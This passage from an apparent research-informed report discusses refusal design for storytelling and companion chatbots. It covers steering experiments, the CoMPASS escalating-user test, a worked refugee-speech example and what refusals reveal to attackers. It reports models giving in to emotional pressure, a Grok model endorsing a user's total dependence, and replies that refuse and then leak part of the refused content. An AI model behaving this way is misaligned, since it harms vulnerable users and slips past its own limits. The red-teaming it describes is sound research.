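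| Replies with an unsafe alternative | 2.1% | 13.4% | 5.5% | 7.2% |

With steering, Llama offered far more safe alternatives, but unsafe ones also rose from about one reply in 50 to more than one in eight. An unsafe reply can open with a proper refusal and then provide part of what it refused, much like the replies Anthropic found in its tests of Claude Fable 5.1, so an operator would need to check the whole reply before sending it. Qwen already offered alternatives most of the time, so steering made almost no improvement.

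Starting with the refusal helped. When Kwon and colleagues steered Llama only towards alternatives, without refusing first, 24.9 percent of the alternatives were unsafe. This may be a reason to keep the acknowledgement in a repair short, so that the limit comes early. The method had little effect on harmless requests. Llama answered 93.6 percent of the safe XSTest prompts with or without steering, while Qwen's rate fell from 96.8 to 95.2 percent with steering.

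### Holding a limit while the user escalates

In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep to a limit when a friendly user won't drop the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 played four people, including a student and a recently widowed retiree, who each began with an ordinary request. Over as many as 12 turns, the user treated the chatbot as a conscious being, sought its affection, came to depend on it, or did all three. A control version of each user did none of these.

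The simulated users had instructions to keep escalating after any caution or advice, and to stop early only if the model had clearly and repeatedly declined or had fully given in. Declining included "engaged refusal", in which the chatbot keeps talking thoughtfully but rejects the particular move, and warmth did not count as giving in.

Each of the eight models had 80 conversations under pressure. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations, 71 ended because the user ran out of realistic ways to push, while 74 of Gemini 3 Flash's ended because the model had given in completely. When the user applied all three kinds of pressure, Gemini's acceptance of claims about its inner life rose by 0.34 points per turn on a scale from 0 to 3, while Haiku's stayed flat. A model can therefore hold a limit for a dozen turns against a user who never lets up. But Haiku's 71 conversations include both flat refusals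 and engaged replies, so they don't show how often it stayed warm.

Claude Sonnet 4 was also the main judge, so a good result for Claude models would be suspect without a second judge. GPT-5.2 scored the same conversations and ranked the eight models in nearly the same order. But the two judges disagreed on 10 of the 24 main comparisons, and the highest average score was 7.1 times the lowest for one judge and 2.4 times for the other. The ranking is reliable enough to help an operator choose a model, but the sizes of the differences are not.

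The test covered only attachment, and a model that turns down a declaration of love might still write a bigoted speech. Twelve turns is also a short conversation for a companion chatbot. In one 36-turn trial, a Grok model ended up calling the user "my beloved" and supporting their choice to live entirely for the model.

### Depicting a fanatic

Some stories need hateful characters, so a storytelling agent has to distinguish depicting a fanatic from endorsing one. A story can show what the fanatic believes, whom the belief attracts and what it leads to without endorsing it. The story endorses the belief when it presents it as correct, for example by having the narrator vouch for it or by building the plot only to prove it.

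A character's role in the story doesn't determine whether their words are acceptable. A hero can be prejudiced, and a good story might show this through whom she refuses to help. Giving the words to a villain doesn't make everything safe, because a polished hateful speech or a workable plan for a crime can be used outside the story whoever delivers it.

Operators can therefore also ask whether the passage would work as propaganda if someone removed the names and posted it. OpenAI's policy on crime draws a similar line, allowing a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not advice that would make a theft materially easier. In fiction, the narrator could describe a speech, quote a fragment of it, and focus the scene on the listeners, without producing a finished text that argues for hatred.

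### One demand and five replies

Suppose a user and a storytelling chatbot have spent an hour on a story about Mara, a captain defending a port where refugees have just landed. The user wants Mara to give a rousing speech against the refugees, and wants the refugees named after a real people. When the chatbot declines, the user says that it's only fiction, then that a real author would do it, then that the story is ruined without it.

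| Reply | What the user gets | What happens to the story |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | A speech to copy and share | It continues, with a hateful passage in the context |
| Canned block | A notice unrelated to the scene | It stops, and the user may not know why |
| Silence | Nothing, as if the app had crashed | It stops, and the user will probably resend the demand |
| Bare refusal | A clear limit | It waits for the user to think of something else |
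| Refusal that carries the story on | A clear limit and a new scene | It continues without the speech |

For the last of these, the narrator might say, "I won't write a speech that makes the case for hating them." The narrator could then have Mara climb the steps with a speech someone has handed her, notice a refugee child in the front row, and fold the paper away, and could end by asking who wrote the speech and what Mara does about him.

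The reply gives a sincere writer a conflict, a hidden enemy and a decision to make, but gives a troll nothing worth a screenshot. If the demand comes again, the narrator can repeat the limit and include the fanatic in the story without writing the propaganda. For example, the scene can move to Mara's rival, who delivers the speech behind a closed door while she watches people come out changed.

New scenes may also limit carryover, because the conversation the model continues is then mostly storytelling instead of a run of bare refusals. Nobody has tested this on a storytelling agent.

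If the narrator punishes every bigoted character, the story becomes a lecture, and a user who is co-writing it has good reason to be annoyed. The new scene should leave the outcome open.

### What a refusal tells an attacker

A persistent attacker can learn from every explanation of a refusal. If the narrator says it refused because the request named a real person, the next request will use an invented name and a description that makes the person easy to recognize. Cheng and colleagues showed this danger using simulated patients that adapted.

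An attacker who gets silence or a canned block still learns that the last attempt failed. These responses withhold only the reason, which a sincere user needs more than an attacker does. A better reply briefly states what the agent won't write, without revealing what gave the request away. An attacker learns almost nothing new from "I won't write a speech that makes the case for hating them," whereas a long justification gives them several points to dispute.

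The reason for refusing should also stay the same. If the narrator cites the audience's age the first time and historical accuracy the second, the user will try to satisfy each condition in turn. Only the limit and its reason need to stay fixed. The acknowledgement and the next scene can change each time, which lets the user continue the story and avoids the dead end that Deng and colleagues describe.

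The agent can offer less as refusals accumulate. It might answer the first two demands by writing a new scene. For the third and fourth, it could restate the limit and offer a choice of two directions without writing either. At the fifth, it could pause the story and say that it will resume when the user picks one. The operator would need the tools for ending a conversation only after that. If the user accepts a scene and moves on, the count of demands should fall again. Luria, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, recommends more natural ways out of a conversation, including letting people pause, and these steps would provide some.

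If a user says they want to use a speech from the story to turn people against their actual neighbours, a storytelling chatbot should stop immediately. Under OpenAI's policy, models should likewise disengage politely when a user states a clear intent to harm, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed. But if someone in despair keeps demanding that a companion chatbot agree they are worthless, it should keep refusing and continue the conversation, because withdrawing could seem to confirm the belief.

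The number of steps is a guess that an operator would have to test. More steps give sincere users more chances to return to the story, but each new scene also adds a risk that the model will write part of what it refused.
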